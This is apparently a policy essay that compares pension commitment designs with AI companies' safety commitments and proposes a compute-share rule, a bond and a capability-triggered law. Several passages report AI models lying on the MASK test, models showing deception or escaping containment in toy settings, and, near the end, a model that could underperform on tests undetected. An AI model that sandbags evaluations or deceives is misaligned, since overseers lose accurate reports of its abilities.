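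A measurable trigger leaves less room to dispute whether a condition has been met. Sweden's pension agency, for example, calculates its ratio from past data. The AI company xAI also set a numerical limit on how often its models could lie in a test called MASK. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, far above the limit. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. The limit made the problem easy to see, but xAI still decided which models it covered.

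Some political scientists put more weight on who benefits once a rule is in place. Patashnik and Weaver argue in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020) that analysts usually ask whether a policy can pass, and rarely whether it will then create supporters or opponents. Patashnik finds in *Reforms at Risk* that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of interests around a policy. Airline deregulation, for example, abolished the agency that had controlled American fares and routes, so restoring those controls would have meant building a new agency.

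The higher American pension age, however, has lasted 43 years, though it is hard to name an organised group that gains from it. For AI companies, one possible group of supporters is their own recruits. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This may well spread a practice that costs little, but it did not preserve the promise to pause.

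A narrow, public exit can let a party deal with an emergency without giving up the whole commitment. The locked savings account in the Philippines allowed withdrawals to pay a hospital bill, and nobody used the exception in the first six months. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes an American rule for medical devices that use AI. The maker can agree with the regulator in advance on which changes it may make later, and any other change may need a new review.

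But a public exit clause may still be easy to use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on 90 days' notice, and North Korea did so in 2003. Anthropic's policy had an escape clause, but the company rewrote the policy instead of using it. Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of the change, that he expected using the clause to alarm nobody. Other developers would then have learned that they could scrap any such promise that became inconvenient.

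Commitments that rival parties wrote together have the best record, with some exceptions. Both American parties passed the higher pension age, and five Swedish parties agreed on the balance ratio. But two Republicans and a Democrat sponsored Gramm–Rudman–Hollings, and Congress abandoned its targets within five years. It also matters which opponents sign. In Poland, a smaller opposition party, Palikot's Movement, voted for the higher pension age, but Law and Justice, which won the next election, voted against it.

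Parties compete for votes much as companies compete for customers, so a cross-party pension deal solves a collective action problem. That makes it better evidence for AI than savers' behavior. Rivals stood to gain from five of the 15 commitments in the table, and none of the five has survived a long, costly test intact. But removing competition doesn't guarantee that a commitment will hold, since Congress, with support from both parties, blocked the cuts in doctors' fees.

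How hard a commitment is to reverse also matters. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Taken literally, this would mean that no pension law is a commitment, because parliaments can repeal them. But repealing a pension law requires many more people to agree than changing Anthropic's policy did, which needed only the company's leadership and board.

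### Why commitments were reversed

The reversals had at least five causes, and a design borrowed from pensions deals with some of them much better than others.

| Cause | Clear examples | What a pension-style design can do |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation when the cost arrives | Doctors' fees, Germany's 2008 pension increase, Slovakia's link to life expectancy | A good deal for savers and less for governments, by deciding early and making the measure the default |
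| Competition | Anthropic's pause | Little, unless the rivals bind themselves together |
| Changed beliefs | Anthropic's three-month testing interval | Something, if the drafters foresee what might change and include a formula for it |
| Changed office-holders | Poland's pension age, Germany's demographic factor, federal AI safety requirements in the US | A good deal, if the likely successors help write the rule |
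| A trigger nobody could read | Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons | Little, except to replace the trigger with a date or with past data |

Giving in to temptation and changing one's beliefs can look alike from outside, so it helps to ask what the party had learned. The main governing party in Slovakia approved the link to life expectancy in 2012, and De Tavernier and Boulhol report that the same party abolished it in 2019 under political pressure. A change of government does not explain the reversal, and apparently no discovery about life expectancy does either, so temptation is the remaining explanation.

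The American federal safety requirements are the clearest AI example of new office-holders reversing a measure. Rost notes that an executive order of January 2025 revoked them. The previous president had created them by executive order, so his successor could remove them the same way.

Anthropic's withdrawal is harder to classify. The company gave several reasons, including unclear thresholds and the lack of regulation. Karnofsky says the main reason was to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time.

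Competition looks like the main reason the promise failed, and the unclear test made the problem worse. With a perfect test, Anthropic would have known exactly when to stop, but it would still have had to stop alone. If competitors had reliably made the same promise, Anthropic could have handled an unclear test by assuming the worst, as it had before. Karnofsky writes that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry were sure to do so too, though he doesn't find that plausible.

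Karnofsky also denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some firms close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. In the two-company game, each company got 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced. But if B is behind, a joint halt leaves it in second place, worth 1, while a race gives it a chance to overtake, worth 2. A's conditional promise then fails, because B would rather race than join a halt, even one that A keeps perfectly. B would halt only if an outside penalty for racing or reward for halting were worth more than 1.

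The EU's postponement doesn't fit any of the five causes well, since late preparation by public bodies was largely to blame.

Rules can also fail in less visible ways than repeal. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a review of Patashnik's book, describes what Patashnik calls "smothering", in which a reform stays on the books while new policies destroy its spirit. Germany's sustainability factor is still law, but the guaranteed pension level blocks much of its effect. An AI company could similarly keep a threshold while gradually raising what counts as crossing it.

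### Where the pension analogy breaks

An AI company that spends six months on safeguards may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, whereas an employee who puts 10 per cent of pay into a pension doesn't lose their job to a colleague who saves nothing. High take-up of a pension plan is therefore weak evidence about whether a company will accept a costly rule that binds it alone.

Pension liabilities are also much easier to estimate than the danger from a new model, though forecasters have made large mistakes. The OECD shows that in 1994 the United Nations expected women in today's member countries to have an average of 2.01 children in 2025. The latest estimate is 1.46, about 27 per cent lower. But forecasters could see the error growing for thirty years, and a fall in births takes two decades to affect the workforce, so a government has time to notice and adjust.

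AI developers get less warning and have no count of births to check their forecasts against. Rost makes a similar comparison with nuclear inspections. An inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium without needing to be as capable as what they inspect. A test of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

The third difference is that inertia helps people keep a Save More Tomorrow commitment but works against a commitment to pause AI training. Someone who joins the savings plan and then forgets about it saves more, whereas a training run continues if everyone at the company carries on as usual. Financial pressure also favours continuing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, 11 days before it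 announced a delay of at least six weeks. It now has public shareholders, many of whom presumably bought shares expecting new models.

Large organisations also run on defaults, though, and a safety rule can become one. The best evidence is Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse. Departments with different managers and priorities had to build the classifiers into working products, keep their costs down, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Because the written policy had made strong protection a declared goal, anyone who wanted to weaken the protections met resistance. Staff often pointed out that they would have to explain a change in the next update of the company's public report on its safeguards.

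Karnofsky led the later rewrite and has an interest in showing that such policies work without a threat to pause. Still, the account is plausible. As with a pension default, keeping the safeguard took less effort than removing it.

This sort of inertia seems to need a target that staff think they can reach. Karnofsky writes that once the first set of stricter safeguards was in place, the next level seemed daunting and abstract, and the urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. The safeguards that became routine also let Anthropic keep selling its models. OpenAI's monitoring rules show that a company can make a short stop the default when an alarm goes off, but no developer has yet made a months-long halt the default.

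### What would an old rule require today?

One check on companies that can raise their thresholds a little at a time is to apply an earlier standard. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online post, proposes that developers act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Its example is a hypothetical 2020 rule that would halt development if AI appeared to deceive or behave in misaligned ways, broke out of containment in a toy example, or became somewhat able to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things, or nearly. The post concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies fully implement them.

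The argument is useful because people get used to each new ability, and a result that would once have caused alarm becomes an ordinary line in a test report. For anyone who doubts that models have truly crossed these lines, the post also argues that developers should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it definitely is.

But its author wrote the 2020 rule already knowing what later models would do. Someone writing in 2020 might have chosen other signs, including some that turned out to be harmless. "Some degree" of agency now describes products that millions of people use at work. Years of experience with them are a legitimate reason to revise that threshold, but familiarity alone is not. The proposed pause might also never end, because ending it requires agreement among researchers who disagree about a great deal.

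The check is much stronger with rules that companies actually wrote. One was a threshold based on a model's ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic removed this threshold in February 2026, as it became harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since, so the old rule would probably apply by now.

Anthropic has also changed the remaining threshold. The near-doubling of pace that METR found in November would come very close to the threshold in version 3.0, but under the July wording it isn't enough by itself. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each change, but both made the threshold harder to cross as its models approached it.

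The same exercise gives a mixed result for OpenAI. The threshold that Astra reached had not changed since 2025, but the standard for release had changed since 2023. The first framework would have required protections that lowered a critical model's grade by two levels, to medium, before release. The version that OpenAI applied to Astra required only safeguards that OpenAI itself judged sufficient.

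## A design for AI companies and for governments

Save More Tomorrow takes its contributions from pay rises that employees have not yet received. An AI company could similarly fund safety research out of computing power it has not yet acquired.

### A quarter of every increase

Suppose a company promises that a quarter of every increase in its computing power will go to safety work, until safety work has 20 per cent of the total. (These figures are only examples, as are the terms of the bond and the law described later.) If the company starts with 100 units and uses 10 of them for safety, then at a total of C units safety work gets

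10 + 0.25 × (C − 100)

| Total | Safety work | Other work | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 150 | 22.5 | 127.5 | 15% |
| 200 | 35 | 165 | 17.5% |
| 300 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| 400 | 80 | 320 | 20% |

Other work keeps its existing computing power and gets three-quarters of each increase, so no department has to give anything up. The increases happen by default, so anyone who wants to stop them has to propose doing so. The trigger is a quantity that the company already counts and outsiders can estimate, so nobody has to judge whether a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates this quantity for five large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

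Unlike a saver, though, the company falls behind competitors that don't make the same sacrifice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, or doubled about every six months. A company growing that fast would go from 100 to 300 units of computing power in nine and a half months. From then on it would have 80 per cent of its computing power for other work instead of 90 per cent, which would set that work back by about a month. Anthropic accepted a longer delay for a single model in November.

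A 10 per cent starting share is probably more than companies devote to safety now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives an estimate of 6 per cent, but this covers only one week and only research and development. If research and development took 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power, safety's share of the total would be about 4 per cent. Starting from 4 units, the same rule would reach its cap at 420 units, after a little over a year of growth at that pace.

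A share of growth also keeps its value better than a fixed amount. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. If a company pledges 20 units out of 100 and its total then grows to 800, the pledge covers only 2.5 per cent.

Others would tie the share to what models can do. The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) uses a score that combines many capability tests. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. Such a trigger follows the danger more closely than one based on computing power. But a company can influence its models' test scores, whereas it can escape a computing-power trigger only by hiding chips or not acquiring them.

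### Calling other work safety

The easiest way to evade the rule is to relabel work. Suppose the company has 200 units and owes 35 to safety. It uses 20 for real safety research and counts 15 units of ordinary reinforcement learning as "alignment", because this training makes the model follow instructions better. The company appears to comply, but the real share is still 10 per cent. The label has some basis, since following instructions better may make the model both safer and easier to sell.

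A company could fill most of the quota with monitoring alone, without doing any research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports on the system OpenAI introduced in August. If a company monitored all its work with the same overhead, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or 17 per cent of the total. The simplest solution is to require monitoring separately.

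A company could also give its safety staff the oldest chips, or rent capacity through a partner and leave it out of the total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip type and hours, so that auditors can weight the hours by chip type and classify the jobs. They think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing power, the error would be 18 units out of 300, nearly a third of what the company must give to safety.

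Companies do not yet keep accounts this good. Gan notes that Anthropic's own estimate relied on best-effort labels. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures.

If companies had to publish their safety work, how they labelled it would matter less. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have companies publish the code and results of all work that counts towards the minimum share of computing power that the law requires for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But staff might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make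 the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggests starting the minimum at about 5 per cent, where little would be lost even if companies misused all of it, and raising it to perhaps 25 per cent once the arrangement works.

### Fixing a share before anyone knows what works

A company that makes this promise now doesn't know how much safety research will achieve. Gan's paper studies a regulator with the same problem. In the model, a developer at full speed uses 50 per cent of its growing computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI on the way, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, and also tries 25 per cent.

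Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces all later danger:

danger = danger without that knowledge × e^(−S)

When S reaches 0.69, the danger has halved. In the main version, half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. At a share of s per cent, the speed of learning compared with the starting speed is

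½ + ½√(s/5)

This formula gives 1.21 at 10 per cent and 1.5 at 20 per cent, so doubling safety's share under the company rule would speed up learning by only about a quarter.

The regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, subject to two limits. Customers may lose only a limited amount of service (about two months' worth in the main case), and no capability may arrive more than a year late. The regulator must fix the shares before knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In some, the research is much less productive than expected. In others, its results lose value as models get stronger, or safety work also makes models more capable.

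Gan chooses among the possible rules by their worst regret. A rule's regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best rule the regulator could have picked if it had known the truth. The regulator picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest. Take two invented rules:

| | Risk if safety research works well | Risk if it works badly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 30% | 60% | 2 points |
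| Rule B | 36% | 58% | 6 points |

The regulator picks rule A, although B has the lower risk in the worst case. The method needs no estimate of how likely each case is, which helps when nobody has good grounds for one. But the choice can depend heavily on which cases the modeller lists.

In the main case, customers can use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs after the 18 months. Under the chosen rule, safety's share of computing power then rises to 14.5 per cent. The increase comes from customers' share, and capability research stays at 50 per cent.

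| How safety research turns out | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed rule | Risk under the best rule, knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 75.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Also advances capabilities | 75.0% | 58.7% | 53.2% |

In the ten of 13 descriptions that assume safety work does not advance capabilities, choosing the shares in advance raised the risk by at most 0.28 points, whatever the limit on lost service. The increase is small because the regulator knows in advance how much service customers will lose under each rule, and the same rules are among the best however productive the research is. When safety work does advance capabilities, choosing in advance can raise the risk by as much as 5.9 points in the main case. Customers then lose less service from extra safety work than the regulator assumed, so the regulator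 has required too little of it.

Uncertainty about how well safety research will work is therefore a weak reason to postpone a commitment, at least in this model. Uncertainty about how much that research speeds up capabilities matters more, which is another reason to audit it. The second row of the table also shows that a rule can have zero regret and still leave catastrophe almost certain.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Gan models one developer, which has no reason to cheat, and a regulator that can see exactly how the developer uses its computing power. The model represents competition from a rival only as a one-year limit on delay. The risk figures are one group's judgements, not measurements.

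The model also suggests that the company rule should give safety a larger share early and a smaller one later, rather than the reverse. A constant 14.8 per cent for safety lowers the risk to 57.7 per cent. For the same loss to customers, giving safety 25.8 per cent until the developer is 30 per cent of the way to the final level of capability, and 5 per cent afterwards, lowers it to 52.1 per cent. Early knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less while models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. A share that starts low and climbs, as in a pension plan, makes sense only if it finishes climbing before the dangerous period begins. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts of between 2027 and 2030 for fully automated coding, so a company that wanted to use this rule would have to start soon.

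### A law that applies when nobody can rule out the danger

A government could write the following law for a single capability.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A named body reports that it cannot rule out that a model could coach a novice to make a biological weapon |
| Test | The body's own trials, with access like an employee's |
| Measure | Secure weights, protections against misuse, and no wider release until both work |
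| Deadline | 30 days after the report |
| Enforcer | A regulator that can stop a release, subject to the courts |
| Escape clause | A recorded vote in the legislature, which suspends the duties for 90 days |

The finding expires after 12 months. Before then, the body must test the model again, and it can renew the finding only if it still can't rule out the capability. Without an expiry date, a finding could last indefinitely, because no test can prove that a model lacks a capability. If the body hasn't finished the new tests in time, the finding continues for up to six more months, so that a government can't end the duties just by cutting the body's staff.

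Suppose the body reports on 1 March and the duties start on 31 March. If the legislature votes on 1 June to suspend them, they return on 30 August unless it votes again. Congress blocked Medicare's cuts in doctors' fees through repeated postponements, but those cuts grew each time, which made the next postponement more tempting. A suspension here wouldn't have that effect, because the safeguards due on 30 August are the same ones suspended in June. The law should still forbid some actions during a suspension, such as publishing a model's weights, because reinstating the duties could not undo them.

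A recorded vote is only a modest obstacle. A majority that can suspend the law can usually repeal it too, and members of Congress were willing to vote in public for higher fees for doctors. But the vote requires opponents of the safeguards to act and explain themselves, and a 90-day suspension gives a legislature a less drastic option than repeal in a real emergency.

The body will probably often be unable to rule out a capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for evaluators with deep access. Suppose ten models need testing, one is dangerous, and the tests can clear four-fifths of the harmless ones. The duties would then apply to the dangerous model and about two harmless ones. That is acceptable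 if the duties are mainly good security and protection against misuse, but much less acceptable if they include a long halt.

Legislators also need to know what they are voting on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. The law should therefore let the body brief legislators in private on anything it can't publish.

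The body also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed federal framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI, the US government's testing body, did not finish evaluating it in time. Under the law sketched here, a capability is not ruled out until the body finishes its test, so delay doesn't help the developer. But if the body were short of money, delays would hold back harmless models. IFP, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

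The law could cover any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours this approach because some dangers, such as sabotage by insiders and the handling of secret algorithms, come from a company's activities rather than from the properties of one model.

### What it takes to deter a reversal

Nothing in the company rule stops the company from dropping it. One remedy is a bond, a sum the company deposits with an outside trustee and forfeits if it goes back on the rule. The bond deters a reversal only if

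size of the bond × chance of forfeiture > gain from reversal

If the company would gain $2 billion from a breach and the chance of forfeiture is 50 per cent, the bond has to exceed $4 billion to deter it. At a 10 per cent chance the bond would have to exceed $20 billion, and at 90 per cent about $2.2 billion. Better auditing can therefore make a much smaller bond sufficient. Forfeiture requires at least two steps, because someone has to detect the breach and the trustee then has to keep the money despite the company's legal challenges. If each step is 70 per cent likely, the overall chance is 49 per cent.

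A bond costs the company money even when it keeps its promise. If the trustee's account pays 4 per cent a year and the company could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, a $4 billion bond costs it $240 million a year.

A fixed sum may not deter for long. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that sums that are very large today might seem trivial if AI greatly enlarges the economy, and that the people in charge, or their aims, can change. The bond could instead be a tenth of annual revenue. A company with $40 billion of revenue would deposit $4 billion. If its revenue tripled, the bond would rise to $12 billion, which would deter gains of up to $6 billion at the same 50 per cent chance of losing it. Someone other than the company should set the percentage, because most clients in the Philippine savings trial chose the smallest penalty on offer.

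The amount forfeited should also grow with the size of the breach. If the company lost the whole bond for falling one unit short, auditors would hesitate to report small breaches, and the chance of forfeiture would drop. A company that has already lost its bond has no money at stake, so it should have to replace the bond before it can train another large model. Enforcing that would probably require a law.

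No bond is likely to deter managers who think they are about to win a race for superintelligence. A bond is not useful for a government either, because the government would pay the penalty to itself. The law is protected by the effort it takes to assemble a majority against it, which is greater if rival parties wrote the law together.

### How strictly to bind

Stricter terms make every reversal less likely, including the ones that ought to happen. They reduce the risk of dropping a commitment that is still right (wrongful reversal), as Germany arguably did when it suspended its pension formula, but increase the risk of keeping one that has turned out to be wrong (wrongful adherence), as happened when the pandemic bonds paid nothing for Ebola in the Congo.

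Let q be the chance that the commitment will still be right when the pressure comes. Let R be the harm from a wrongful reversal and A the harm from wrongful adherence. Stricter terms cut the chance of reversal by x if the commitment is right, and by y if it is wrong. They are worth having if

q × x × R > (1 − q) × y × A

Suppose q, the chance that the commitment is still right, is 70 per cent, R is 10, A is 4, and stricter terms cut the chance of reversal by 40 percentage points whether or not the commitment is still right. The left side is 0.7 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.8 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.48, so the stricter terms are worth it. If q were only 20 per cent, R would have to be more than four times A for the stricter terms to be worth it.

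Someone who can't estimate q can use Gan's criterion instead. Loose terms have a regret of 0.4 × 10 = 4 if the commitment proves right, and strict terms have a regret of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 if it proves wrong, so strict terms are again the better choice.

A good escape clause lets a party out when the commitment is wrong, but not when it is merely expensive. The annual retest in the law does this.

The answer differs from one safeguard to another, so a single law should not bind them all equally.

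| Safeguard | Harm if wrongly dropped | Harm if wrongly kept | Suitable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing a model's weights | Nobody can recall a stolen copy | Money and slower work | Very hard to suspend |
| A share of computing power for safety | Research comes too late | Wasted chips, about a month's delay | A bond, with a yearly review |
| A halt to training | Possibly a catastrophe | Lost benefits, and perhaps a reckless rival in the lead | Short halts that the body must renew |

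If R is large enough, the test favours strict terms even when q is tiny, so almost any rule against catastrophe would pass. But wrongful adherence can also lead to catastrophe if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that strict rules can push development to places with less oversight and delay useful innovation. These risks are a reasonable argument against a long halt, but a weak one against securing model weights, which is useful under almost any forecast.

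### Fixing the wrong measure

Both designs could rely on a measure that turns out not to matter. Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a rule whose proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. Computing power is a doubtful proxy for safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the share used for safety doesn't directly measure the effort. A company short of good safety researchers could meet its quota by running huge, pointless experiments.

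Fixing how much the company must give up, but not in what form, would help. With an independent reviewer's agreement, the company could spend the market value of the computing power on salaries or outside grants. After two years the reviewer could propose a better measure, and the old one would stay in force until the new one was ready.

AI Futures Project would eventually replace measures of this kind with a limit on risk itself, as estimated by several outside assessors. In its example, each company may run roughly a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month. For three companies over 18 months, that adds up to

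1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42

or 42 per cent, which shows how bad the group thinks the alternatives are. A risk limit aims at the right thing, but the group concedes that the assessments would be subjective and that companies would press the assessors for low numbers. A crude measure that an auditor can count seems a better place to start.

### Gaming the test

A developer could train a model to do badly on the body's tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. That may be too optimistic, since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to.

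Under the law sketched here, if the body doesn't trust a test, whether the capability exists remains an open question and the developer's duties stay in force. This wording of the trigger gives developers a reason to help build tests that work. If they had to accept safeguards only once the body had proved a capability, they would gain from tests that show nothing. The duties should also stay in force when a developer withholds evidence.

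The developer could still pressure the people who run the tests, as finance officials allegedly did with Canada's Chief Actuary. Giving the head of the testing body a fixed term and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests would make this harder. Testers also need less courage to report honestly that they "cannot rule out" danger than to say that a valuable model is dangerous.

### Rivals outside the rule

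The company rule is a small enough burden that a leading developer could probably adopt it alone. In Gan's model, the developer can avoid even a short delay by taking the computing power from customers instead of from capability research. But it would lose revenue, and the model ignores how that would affect the number of chips it can buy later. Gan also calculates that slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to reduce risk for a company with Anthropic's 2026 accounts, so such a company would have to choose between saving money and keeping its place in the race.

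A law solves this problem among the developers it covers, but foreign developers can continue development. In The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, Anthropic concedes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that without strict verification other countries might ignore a pause and take the lead.

AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. That is enough time for a few short halts, but not for an open-ended one. Slowing down might even preserve the lead, if companies used the time to make their models harder to steal.

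The law could therefore limit each halt to three months and let the named body end it early if a foreign developer is about to overtake the halted one. The body should make that judgement, not the developer that wants to resume. If the body can't tell how close the rival is, the halt should run the full three months.
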